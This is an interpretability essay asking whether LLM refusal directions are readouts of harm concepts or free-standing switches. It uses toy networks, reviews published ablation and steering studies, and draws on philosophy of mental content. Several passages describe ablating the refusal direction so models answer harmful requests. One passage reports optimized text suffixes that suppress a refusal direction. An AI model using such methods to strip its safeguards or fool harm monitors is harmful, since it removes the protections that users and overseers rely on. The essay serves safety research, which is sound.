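# Criteria for When a Behavior Direction Inherits Its Meaning from Concept Features

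## What is a behavior direction, and what would it mean for one to inherit a concept's meaning?

A behavior direction is a direction in a neural network's internal activations that controls something the network does. The best-studied example is refusal. Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer most requests and refuse others, usually with a stock phrase like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". In many of these models, researchers have found a single direction that controls whether the model refuses. When they push the activations along it, the model refuses even harmless requests, such as listing the health benefits of yoga.

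A model that refuses harmful requests probably also represents whether a request is harmful. The direction that controls refusal may get its meaning from that representation, so that a high value means "this is harmful, therefore refuse". It may instead respond to separate cues, learned in safety training, that happen to occur in most harmful requests. In either case, the model would behave the same way on ordinary requests.

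### Activations, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current chat models, the vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back in. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Because the layers only add to it, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this decomposition as central to the study of how these networks work internally.

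Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. A direction is a vector of length 1, such as (0.6, 0.8). Its value on an input is how far the input's activation extends along it, which we find by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. For an input with activation (4, 7), the value is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.

Many researchers think that networks store concepts as directions of this kind. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they regard the idea that concepts correspond to directions as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. A concept feature is a direction (or a small subspace) whose value tracks a property of the world or of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. A behavior direction is one for which changing the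 value changes what the model does. One direction can satisfy both definitions, since the first concerns its relation to the input and the second its effect on the output.

The usual way to find a direction, called difference-in-means, is to subtract one average activation from another. Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two harmless requests produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and their difference is (3, 4). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The harmful requests' activations have values of 8 and 7.6 along this direction, and the harmless requests' activations have values of 3 and 2.6.

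### Three ways to intervene

A direction that separates two groups of requests might not affect what the model does next. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations as the model runs and look at the output.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to an activation. Adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (3, 4), to the harmless activation (1, 3) gives (4, 7). The value along the direction rises from 3 to 8, and in this tiny example the harmless request now has the same activation as one of the harmful ones.

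Directional ablation removes an activation's component along the direction. The harmful activation (4, 7) has the value 8, so it loses 8 × (0.6, 0.8) and becomes (−0.8, 0.6), which has the value 0. The harmless activation (1, 3) also becomes (−0.8, 0.6), so later layers could not use this vector to distinguish the two requests.

Interchange patching, also known as activation patching, copies part of the activations from one input's run into another's. The documentation of *pyvene* (2024), a software library for such experiments, gives the example of running a model on "The capital of Spain is" while a few of its internal numbers take the values they have for "The capital of Italy is". In the two-dimensional example, the harmless request (1, 3) has the value 3 along the direction. Giving the harmful activation (6, 5) that value and leaving the rest unchanged produces (3.24, 1.32). *Causal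 Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) places all three interventions in one theory of causal models, in which patching fixes a variable to the value it would have had under a different input. Patching has an advantage over the other two because the patched value is one that the model actually produces, whereas ablation in the example sets the value to 0, and none of the four requests comes near 0.

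### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made behavior directions a subject of their own with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 openly available chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction by taking the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

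In Llama-3 8B, ablating the direction reduced the share of replies to harmful requests that contained a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe from 97% to 15%. To test whether adding the direction causes refusal, they estimated the log-odds that a reply to a harmless request would open with a typical refusal word. With the direction added, the average was above zero in all 13 models, ranging from 0.13 in Llama-3 70B (equivalent to a 53% chance of refusing) to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B (more than 99.9%). They had discarded any candidate direction for which this average was not positive, so the result shows that each of the 13 models contains a direction with this effect, but not that every direction separating harmful from harmless requests would have it.

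With the refusal direction removed, Llama-3 8B could still write "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when the user asked it to repeat those words, so the direction represents more than the vocabulary of refusal. When the direction was added, models also gave reasons for refusing harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked about yoga, replied that yoga could be dangerous and might strain the body, and it declined to list present continuous verbs because this would be "illegal and unethical". The added vector may have made the model represent these requests as harmful. But the model would give the same kind of excuse if the vector only made it begin a refusal, because nearly every refusal in its training data went on to mention harm.

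Evidence from base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse, is more suggestive. Arditi and colleagues took the direction from four chat models and measured its activation in the corresponding base models. Activation was already high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones, although base models do not refuse. They concluded that safety training reuses an existing representation instead of building a new one. The result is equally consistent with the direction tracking harm and with it tracking crime vocabulary, which a base model would also have learned.

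The researchers wrote that the meaning of the directions "remains unclear", that "refusal direction" was a functional description, and that the directions might stand for "harm" or "danger" or for nothing that has a simple name. An earlier post by the same group, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, sketched the direction as a "should refuse" feature through which many kinds of harmful request pass before the model refuses. They also wrote there that they did not fully understand how the model computes the direction from harmful text, which matters because what a direction means depends at least partly on what sets it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) later challenged the claim of a single direction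 by identifying several within one model.

### What the contrast mixes together

The problem starts with extraction, because a difference in means between harmful and harmless requests captures several differences at once. Besides being harmful, the harmful requests are ones that a well-behaved chat model is about to refuse. The two sets also differ in wording and topic. In Arditi and colleagues' study, the harmful set includes requests about phishing and computer viruses, while the harmless set includes requests for a Memorial Day speech and for a sentence in the negative form.

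The two-dimensional example shows why averages cannot separate harm from refusal when the two always occur together in the sample. Suppose that harm adds (3, 0) to an activation and that an impending refusal adds (0, 4). If every harmful request gets both and every harmless request gets neither, the difference in means is (3, 4). A single feature that adds (3, 4) would give the same result. Separating harm from refusal requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Arditi and colleagues removed such cases from the data they used to choose among candidate directions. That was reasonable for finding a direction that controls refusal, but it meant that the model refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one in those data.

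A direction's name may not match the contrast used to extract it. Strictly, a harm direction separates harmful from harmless requests, while a refusal direction separates refused requests from answered ones. The well-known refusal direction is extracted using the first contrast, so it is a harm direction by that definition, though its effect is on refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues use both names for the same difference in means within a few lines of each other. In their conference slides for *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues asked about such clusters of activations: "Harmfulness? Refusal? A mix of two?" They argued that models encode the two separately. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still follows the 2024 method, taking its refusal direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts.

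The effect of wording on refusal deserves more attention than it usually gets. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added one harm-related word with no role in the request to the end of 130 prompts that all eight of their models had previously answered. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. They then built a direction by comparing activations when a prompt ended in a harm word, such as "bomb", with activations when the same prompt ended in a neutral word of the same length, such as "garden". They averaged the difference over 96 prompts and 24 word pairs. Because the request stayed the same, the direction did not depend on the usual contrast between kinds of request. Steering with 1.5 times the average difference still raised refusal by 4 to 39 points, while random directions of the same size changed it by at most 2 points.

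The refusal direction may still be more than a word detector. In a test on one of the models, Zhang and colleagues appended the ten words with the strongest effect to harmless prompts, and in 98.6% of the resulting refusals the model treated the word as part of the request. A stray word may change the model's interpretation of the request, and therefore its estimate of harm. Even a carefully matched pair of words does not cleanly separate the effect of wording from the effect of harm.

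### Readout or free-standing switch

A behavior direction could be either a readout of a concept feature or a free-standing switch. If it is a readout, the concept feature sets its value, so its value changes when the feature changes. A refusal direction, for example, would have a high value because the model represents the request as harmful. The direction would then inherit its meaning from the concept, much as a fuel gauge's needle is about fuel because the level in the tank moves it. If the direction is a switch, it has its own triggers, perhaps certain words or the general look of a dangerous request, and it keeps working when the concept feature changes or disappears.

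Two houses have smoke alarms. In one, a smoke sensor rings the bell. In the other, a timer rings it every evening at six, when the owner fries dinner and fills the kitchen with smoke. In both houses, comparing smoky moments with clear ones (difference-in-means) reveals a wire that carries current when there is smoke. Cutting that wire (ablation) silences the bell, and putting current through it (steering) makes the bell ring in clean air. All three methods give the same results whether the wire leads to a sensor or a timer. To tell the houses apart, one has to fry something at noon, go out for dinner, or block the sensor and see whether the bell still rings at six.

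Arditi and colleagues' main results come from intervening on the refusal direction itself. They show that the direction controls refusal, but both hypotheses predict this, so the results can't decide between them. The evidence from base models does concern what feeds into the direction, but it is only correlational. There are also intermediate cases, since a refusal direction might take part of its value from a harm feature and part from a list of alarming words. In all of these cases, as Barez and colleagues caution, a direction that can steer refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal, or may capture only part of that representation.

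The difference matters most when a model's concepts change. Suppose further training teaches a model that a common solvent is an ingredient of a new poison. If refusal is a readout of harm, the model should begin to refuse requests to turn the solvent into the poison, even without training on such refusals. If refusal is a free-standing switch, the model may represent the request as harmful and answer it anyway, because none of the old triggers is present. It could also learn that a question about "killing" a computer process is innocent and keep refusing it, because the word still triggers refusal. The distinction also matters for monitoring. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* notes that people measure how harmful a request is by an activation's similarity to the refusal direction. That is sound if the direction is a readout, but if it is a switch, the measure will fail on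 requests where the triggers don't match the actual harm, which are the requests a monitor most needs to catch.

Four criteria can help decide between the hypotheses. The first, causal dependence, is whether changing the concept feature inside the model changes the value of the behavior direction. The second, counterfactual generalization, is whether the behavior follows the concept to unfamiliar cases and keeps following it after the concept itself has changed. The third, ablation dissociation, is whether one can remove either the behavior or the concept and leave the other intact. The fourth, modularity, is whether the machinery behind the behavior is a separate part that one could alter without altering the machinery behind the concept.

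## If every direction is computed from shared features, can any of them be separate?

All four criteria assume that a behavior direction could be separate from the concept features around it, but the design of a transformer gives some reason to doubt this. Because all layers share one residual stream, the value of any direction in a late layer is a function of what the earlier layers wrote. If a model represents harm in layer 10, a refusal direction in layer 20 is downstream of that representation, whether or not refusal has anything to do with harm. Every refusal direction therefore depends on the model's picture of the world, and so does a direction that tracks French text or the end of a sentence. The triviality problem is that a claim true of every direction can't be used to distinguish a readout from a switch.

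### How much a connection proves

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to calculate these dependencies. The weights one layer uses to write to the stream are multiplied by the weights a later layer uses to read from it. The result is a "virtual weight", which measures how much the later layer picks up from the earlier one. If a harm feature writes along (0.6, 0.8) and a later unit reads along (1, 0), the virtual weight between them is 0.6. It would be exactly 0 only if the two directions were at right angles, which in practice they almost never are. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream typically have a dot product of about 1/64, positive or negative, so nearly every feature has at least a faint connection to nearly every later unit.

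Many of these connections do nothing useful. Some are by-products of fitting many features into a limited number of dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied such by-products in small artificial models in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. A later Anthropic note, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for them in a trained one-layer transformer, whose 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights. For the token "IN", the largest weight on the direct path to the output favored the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths through the model outweighed it, so it had little effect on the predictions. Deleting the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits).

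A refusal direction can therefore have a non-zero weight from a harm feature and still be almost unaffected by it. Finding out requires measuring how much the direction's value changes on real inputs when the harm feature changes. The architecture also allows real separation. Elhage and colleagues point out that each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and that two heads can write to subspaces that don't overlap.

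A direction trivially depends on earlier features, but networks differ in which features feed it, by which paths, and in what one could change without changing the direction.

### Four toy networks

Four small networks illustrate these differences. Each receives two binary inputs, k and m. The input k is 1 if the request contains a dangerous word, and m is 1 if the user has a malicious purpose. A request counts as harmful only if both are 1, so the harm concept is h = k AND m. Real requests can be harmful without containing a dangerous word, but the example leaves these out to keep it simple.

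A single unit can compute h by adding the inputs, subtracting 1 and replacing any negative result with 0:

h = max(0, k + m − 1)

In all four networks, this unit feeds an output that indicates whether the request is harmful, so they all have the concept and use it for something. They differ in how they compute the behavior b, which is 1 when the network refuses.

- **Network A** refuses when the harm unit is on: b = h.
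- **Network B** refuses when it sees a dangerous word: b = k.
- **Network C** has a second unit with its own weights, which computes b = max(0, k + m − 1) directly from the inputs. Nothing passes from h to b.
- **Network D** refuses when the harm unit is on, unless a persona feature p is also on: b = max(0, h − p). The persona might be a character the user has asked the model to play, who answers everything.

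| k | m | Share of requests | h | b in A | b in B | b in C | b in D, p = 0 | b in D, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

The bold entries are the cases where refusal does not match harm. Network B refuses the harmless question about killing a computer process, and Network D answers a harmful request while the persona is on.

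With the shares in the third column, dangerous words and malicious purposes usually occur together, as they probably do in the data researchers collect. In A and C, b equals h on every request. In B, b equals h on 95% of requests, and their correlation is 0.90. If the persona in D is on for one request in nine, regardless of what the user asks, b equals h on 95% of requests there too. People disagree about whether borderline requests are harmful, so a 5% mismatch could easily be mistaken for label noise.

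In all four networks, filtering the requests as Arditi and colleagues did would remove even this difference, because it would delete every case in which b and h differ.

The networks differ in the three respects that avoid the triviality problem. In B, refusal and harm share an input, so refusal "depends on the world model" in the trivial sense, but it doesn't depend on harm. In C, refusal combines the same inputs as harm in the same way, but along a separate path. Further training could change the weights into h without changing b, which is impossible in A. In D, refusal depends on harm and on something else.

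The second unit in C can fairly be called a second harm feature, and b a readout of it, because the unit computes k and m, which is the definition of harm. But the rest of the network uses h as its harm feature. People who ask whether refusal is a readout of harm usually want to know whether refusal will continue to match what the model would otherwise treat as harmful. In C, it will match only as long as both sets of weights stay the same.

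### Why the path is hard to find

A and C give the same answer to every possible request, so testing from outside could not tell them apart as they stand. Looking inside helps, but it can still leave many explanations that fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every sub-network. They found 85 that computed the function perfectly without the rest, and each of these was compatible with about 536 assignments of logic gates to its units on average. They also used interchange patching to look for where the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms might be in the network, and found 159 placements that passed perfectly, with some for each algorithm.

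Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several functions at once, up to four. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same weights for many tasks. But larger networks trained on a single function allowed more explanations. In networks like A and C, a path through h may therefore reproduce the refusals perfectly without being the path the network uses.

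Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss two circuits that always give the same answer but differ in almost the same way as A and C. Each circuit takes two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The first circuit compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. The second also compares the objects in the first pair, but it doesn't use that comparison and instead computes its answer in one step from all four objects.

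One can still redescribe the second circuit as the first by defining a new variable for the comparison it lacks, that of the second pair. This variable can be worked out from the second circuit's comparison of the first pair and its final answer. If the first pair matches and the answer is "same", the second pair must match too. But under this redescription, a simple change to the first circuit, such as fixing the result for the first pair, corresponds to rewriting two parts of the second circuit at once.

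If any redescription is allowed, the triviality problem returns in a worse form. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions, mainly that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps and that no layer loses information about the input. They also learned such maps, even for networks that could not do the task. In one experiment, a language model had to predict "Juana" as the next word in a text where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. With a flexible enough map, untrained models with random weights passed the patching test 100% of the time. When the maps were linear and could only rotate or reflect the activation space, the fit came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

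On this evidence, the claim that refusal is computed from harm has content only if researchers first limit where harm may be represented. Looking for harm only along a direction is one such limit. It could exclude a real harm representation that is curved, but it prevents researchers from building the dependence into the mapping. Geiger and colleagues accept even very contrived mappings as implementations in a minimal sense, but they argue that a mapping explains something only if it also predicts what the system will do in new cases. A test of counterfactual generalization checks for something close to this.

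### What right angles do and don't establish

When two directions r and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation leaves the value along r unchanged in that layer. The next layer, however, can read one direction and write to the other. Refusal could therefore depend on harm even if their directions were perpendicular, so the angle between them is not enough to establish that they are separate.

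Suppose that harm lies along (1, 0) and refusal along (0, 1), and that a harmful request produces the activation (4, 0). The next layer, wired like network A, adds the harm value along the refusal direction, which gives (4, 4). If we ablate harm before this layer, the activation becomes (0, 0) and the refusal value is 0 instead of 4. Refusal therefore depends completely on harm, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

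Overlap can also mislead in the opposite way, by making a direction look dependent on another when it isn't. Suppose harm stays at (1, 0), refusal moves to (0.6, 0.8), and the layer is wired like network B, so that a dangerous word adds 5 units of refusal. The harmless question about killing a computer process then produces 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (3, 4). Its value along the harm direction is 3, although the harm unit is off. Ablating harm leaves (0, 4) and lowers the refusal value from 5 to 3.2. A researcher would probably conclude that refusal takes part of its value from harm, but the value drops only because the two directions overlap.

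Perpendicular directions do prevent this second kind of error. For activations that are sums of a few active features, *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) bounds how much an intervention on one feature can distort a model's output. The bound is tighter when the features are almost perpendicular. Perpendicular directions therefore make an experiment cleaner, but the experiment is still necessary.

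*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a 75° angle between two directions in the chat model Gemma-2-9B-IT, one for refusals of harmful requests and another for refusals in a "self-reference" category. The paper relies on ablating and adding the directions to test their independence, since the angle alone does not establish it. Ablating the first direction selectively reduced refusals of harmful requests, and ablating the second selectively reduced self-reference refusals. This is good evidence that the model has more than one control for refusal, but it does not show whether the first control is a readout of harm.

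### Refusal directions that are independent of each other

Wollschläger and colleagues made the most careful study of independence between directions, but their results are easy to misread as evidence about harm. They started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. This method can find directions that difference-in-means, which subtracts averages, would miss. It also allows extra requirements, such as making the direction perpendicular to a given one.

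Wollschläger and colleagues first used it to find whole regions of refusal directions, which they call cones. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions in which no direction has a negative coefficient. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a refusal cone, then (0.6, 0.8) must control refusal as well. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by ablating 256 directions sampled from it and counting how often the model then complied with harmful requests. The weakest samples became much weaker as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models, and in Gemma 2 2B performance fell sharply beyond four dimensions. Five is therefore closer to an upper limit on what they could find than to a count of separate mechanisms.

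To test whether perpendicular directions act separately, they found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Running the model on 128 harmful requests, they ablated each direction in turn and tracked the other through the layers. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers, much as in the two-dimensional version of network A.

This led them to a stricter definition. Cosine similarity measures how closely an activation lines up with a direction, and equals the value along the direction divided by the activation's length. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

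cos(xₗ, λ) = cos(xₗ with μ ablated, λ) and cos(xₗ, μ) = cos(xₗ with λ ablated, μ).

Here xₗ is the activation at layer l, and "with μ ablated" means that μ is also removed from every earlier layer, so the comparison includes any indirect effect. In words, removing either direction must leave the other's expression unchanged at every layer.

Removing a component shortens the activation, so the activation's cosine with another direction can rise even if its value along that direction stays the same. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.8 with (0, 1). Ablating (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), which raises the cosine to 1, although the value along (0, 1) is still 4. The effect is usually slight in a stream with thousands of dimensions. Removing a direction whose cosine with the activation is 0.2 shortens the activation by only 2%.

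Wollschläger and colleagues then added a penalty for violating the definition and searched again. They found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Each worked less well than the one before, but all worked much better than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of them together worked better than ablating one, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. They applied the penalty only to the first 90% of layers, because applying it near the output constrained the model's replies too much. The directions therefore satisfy the definition approximately, and the last layers could still combine them.

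A search for directions that produce refusal might also find one that the model never uses on its own. To check, the researchers optimized strings of text to add to harmful requests, aiming to suppress the first independent direction and get the model to answer. The strings suppressed the direction, and 36% of the attacks succeeded. Text input can therefore change the direction's value, although strings optimized to do so are a poor guide to what happens on normal requests.

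All of this concerns independence between one refusal direction and another. Suppose a network has two refusal outputs, both wired like network A, so that b₁ = h and b₂ = h. Ablating either output leaves the other unchanged, so they are independent of each other, but both are perfect readouts of harm. If the second output is instead wired like network B, so that b₂ = k, the outputs are still independent, but the second is now a switch. The test gives the same result for both networks because it never changes h.

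A refusal direction that is independent of the difference-in-means direction may still depend on harm. The difference-in-means direction comes from a contrast between harmful and harmless requests, but the researchers selected it for its effect on refusal, and a model may represent harm along other directions too. A direct test would check whether a refusal direction is independent of a harm direction identified by other means, and Wollschläger and colleagues did not run one.

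Even then, the definition would need care because it is symmetric, while reading out goes only one way. In network A, ablating h changes b, but ablating b leaves h unchanged because b comes later. The pair fails the definition only because of the first effect, which is the one that matters for whether b is a readout. The study does establish that ablating one refusal direction may leave other routes to refusal intact. If someone removes a harm feature and the model still refuses, they should check which of its refusal directions is responsible.

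### Taking harm out of a direction

If refusal and harm directions overlap, one could remove the part of the refusal direction that lies along harm and test whether the remainder still makes the model refuse. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reason to doubt that continued refusal would show that refusal has a component unrelated to harm, although the paper applies the subtraction to kinds of harm and not to refusal.

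They studied the chat models Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of 11 categories of risk, such as fraud or privacy violation, they wrote 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests that matched in topic and form. In one pair, one request asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis, and the other asks for a plan to grow heirloom tomatoes the same way. The average difference in activation within the pairs gave a harm vector for each category, and a mixed set of pairs gave a general harm vector. They then removed the part of each category's vector that lay along general harm. If general harm were (1, 0) and the vector for fraud were (3, 4), the remainder would be (0, 4). This remainder, which they call a category residual, is by construction perpendicular to general harm at its own layer.

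Next they added each residual to the activations on harmless requests at one layer and measured general harm in the later layers. Most of the residuals raised it, even though general harm had been removed from them at the layer where they were added. The effect was typically largest when the residual was added in the middle or later layers. It was also larger than the average effect of five random directions perpendicular to general harm, so it was not just a result of disturbing the model.

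There are two plausible explanations. Later layers may compute a general harm signal from more specific ones, such as a signal for fraud. Or the model may represent harm in several dimensions from the start, so removing one average direction leaves the rest. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but either would invalidate the subtraction test. The remainder of a refusal direction could cause refusal by strengthening the harm signal in later layers, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it causes refusal independently of harm.

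Park and colleagues also compared the residuals' effects on judgments of harm and on refusals. They asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm and counted how often the residual changed its answer to yes. Separately, they gave the model the request itself and counted refusals. Across the 11 categories, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.94 in Gemma, 0.81 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen. But in Qwen, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points while causing refusals on only 1.0% of requests. The residual for illegal activity raised judgments of harm by 5.1 points and caused refusals on 7.1% of requests.

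A readout with a high threshold could explain the first of these results, since the model might need a stronger harm signal to refuse than to answer yes to a question. A threshold is harder to reconcile with both results. If a single harm value drove both outputs, the residual that raised judgments of harm more should have caused at least as many refusals, but it caused fewer. Something other than a single harm value seems to affect refusal, judgment or both.

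The evidence for this is thin, however. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 99 requests, in which case the difference in refusals would be seven replies versus one, although the researchers report that their main results held on a second set of requests. They also added the residual only to the tokens of the harmless request when testing judgments, but added it to the formatting tokens after the user's message as well when testing refusals. If the refusal direction depends on information about harm at those later tokens, it would have received a different signal in each test.

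## What fixes the meaning of an internal state: what sets it, what uses it, or why it was built?

We can see every weight in the toy networks, so we know exactly how each network computes refusal, but this doesn't settle what the refusal value means. Network A refuses when its harm unit is on, and network B refuses whenever the request contains a dangerous word. In B, a high value could mean "this request contains a dangerous word", which would always be true. It could also mean "this request is harmful", which would be false when someone asks how to kill a computer process. Philosophers have several theories of content, which try to explain what makes a state about one thing rather than another, and these theories imply different meanings for B's refusal value.

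"Inheriting" a meaning has a strict sense in this literature. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, built tests on a passage in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that mental representations "inherit their contents from the contents of their constituents". The thought of a gray car contains the thought of gray, so nobody can have the first without the second. In Network A, however, the harm unit causes the refusal value but isn't part of it, and steering can raise the refusal value while the harm unit stays off. A behavior direction can inherit a meaning only in the looser sense that a cause passes its meaning on to its effect, and most causes don't do that. For example, an electric current moves the needle of a fuel gauge, but the needle's position represents the fuel level rather than the current.

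### What sets the state

According to informational theories, a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this idea with probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict a property from a network's activations. If carrying information were enough for representation, a successful probe for harm would show that the activations represent harm.

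The usual measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about a property Z. It equals H(Z) − H(Z | state), where H is entropy, or average uncertainty, in bits. Given the shares of requests in the table of toy networks, refusal in A carries 0.99 bits about whether the request is harmful, which is all the uncertainty there was, and refusal in B carries 0.76 bits. But refusal in A also carries 0.76 bits about whether the request contains a dangerous word, so by this measure refusal in each network has both meanings. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe the same problem in neuroscience, where a cell that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a bit of texture.

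One could take a state to mean the property it carries the most information about. Refusal would then mean harm in A and dangerous words in B, where it carries a full bit of information about them. But then refusal in B could never be mistaken, and the possibility of error is central to the subject. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that my belief that today is sunny is true or false partly because of what it is about.

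The philosopher Fred Dretske, who did most to develop the informational approach, held that a state carries the information that a request is harmful only if the request really is harmful. If meaning were information in this sense, false alarms would be impossible. Anything that activated the direction would become part of its meaning, which might then be "harmful, or about killing a process, or in a threatening tone". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Looser notions of information don't identify errors either. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for an object on the right, even though their visual states carry as much information as anyone else's.

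Fodor's solution was asymmetric dependence. Horses and cows seen on a dark night can both cause the thought "horse", but cows cause it only because horses do. If horses stopped causing the thought, cows would stop too, but horses would still cause it even if nobody ever mistook a cow for one again. The thought is therefore about horses, and applying it to a cow is an error. In B, harmful requests cause refusal only because they contain dangerous words, so refusal is about the words. In an imperfect version of A, a question about killing a process might activate the harm unit by mistake. This would cause refusal through the same connection as a harmful request does, so refusal would be about harm, and refusing this question would be an error.

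Researchers can run experiments much like Fodor's thought experiment by cutting one connection in a network and seeing which others stop working. His theory therefore supports causal dependence and ablation dissociation as criteria. A purely informational theory mainly supports counterfactual generalization, because testing new kinds of request shows which property the state still tracks. But Fodor's rule has a weakness when applied to these networks. The harm unit can still cause refusal if we disconnect it from the requests, whereas harmful requests no longer cause refusal if we disconnect the harm unit from refusal. Applied strictly, the rule therefore implies that refusal in A is about the harm unit being on, which is a fact about the network rather than the request.

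### Why the state controls the behavior

Dretske's later theory, from his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, adds history. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain it with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The triggering cause is the heat, which bends a metal strip in a thermostat and so closes a circuit that starts the door's motor. The structuring cause is whatever led someone to connect a thermostat to the door. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house, wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske uses the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement and the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

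On Dretske's theory, an internal state C represents a condition F if C controls some movement M, and C came to control M because it indicates F. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Some state in the rat's brain already goes on and off with the light, but at first it has no effect on the paw. As the rat learns, that state comes to control the pressing because it indicates the light. Dretske held that the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light. It can fail at that function, so it misrepresents if a camera flash sets it off while the light is off.

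Gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, looks a lot like the rat's training. At each step it adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a network computes refusal from both the harm unit h and the dangerous-word input k:

b = w₁h + w₂k

This is network A when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and network B when w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. Let the target t be 1 for harmful requests and 0 for all others, and let training minimize the squared error. Each step then changes w₁ in proportion to the average of h(t − b), and w₂ in proportion to the average of k(t − b). w₁ grows because h is on when more refusal would have reduced the error. So h gains control of refusal because of what it indicates, which is the kind of structuring cause Dretske wanted.

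The same holds for k. If both weights start at zero and the requests come in the same shares as before, both averages are 0.45 on the first step. The weights quickly reach about 0.47 for harm and 0.50 for the dangerous word. After that, only the 5% of requests with a dangerous word but no malicious purpose distinguish the two. Training on them shifts control from the word to the concept about 38 times more slowly than the network first learned to refuse. If the training data contain no such requests, both weights stop at 0.5 and the direction stays half readout and half switch.

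So gradient descent can be the structuring cause, but it doesn't favor concepts over their cues. If training rewarded network B for refusing harmful requests, and dangerous words came to control refusal because they usually indicated harm, then refusal in B arguably represents harm. That would make B's refusal of the question about killing a process a real mistake. In that case, a free-standing switch can mean "harmful" without inheriting that meaning from the network's harm feature.

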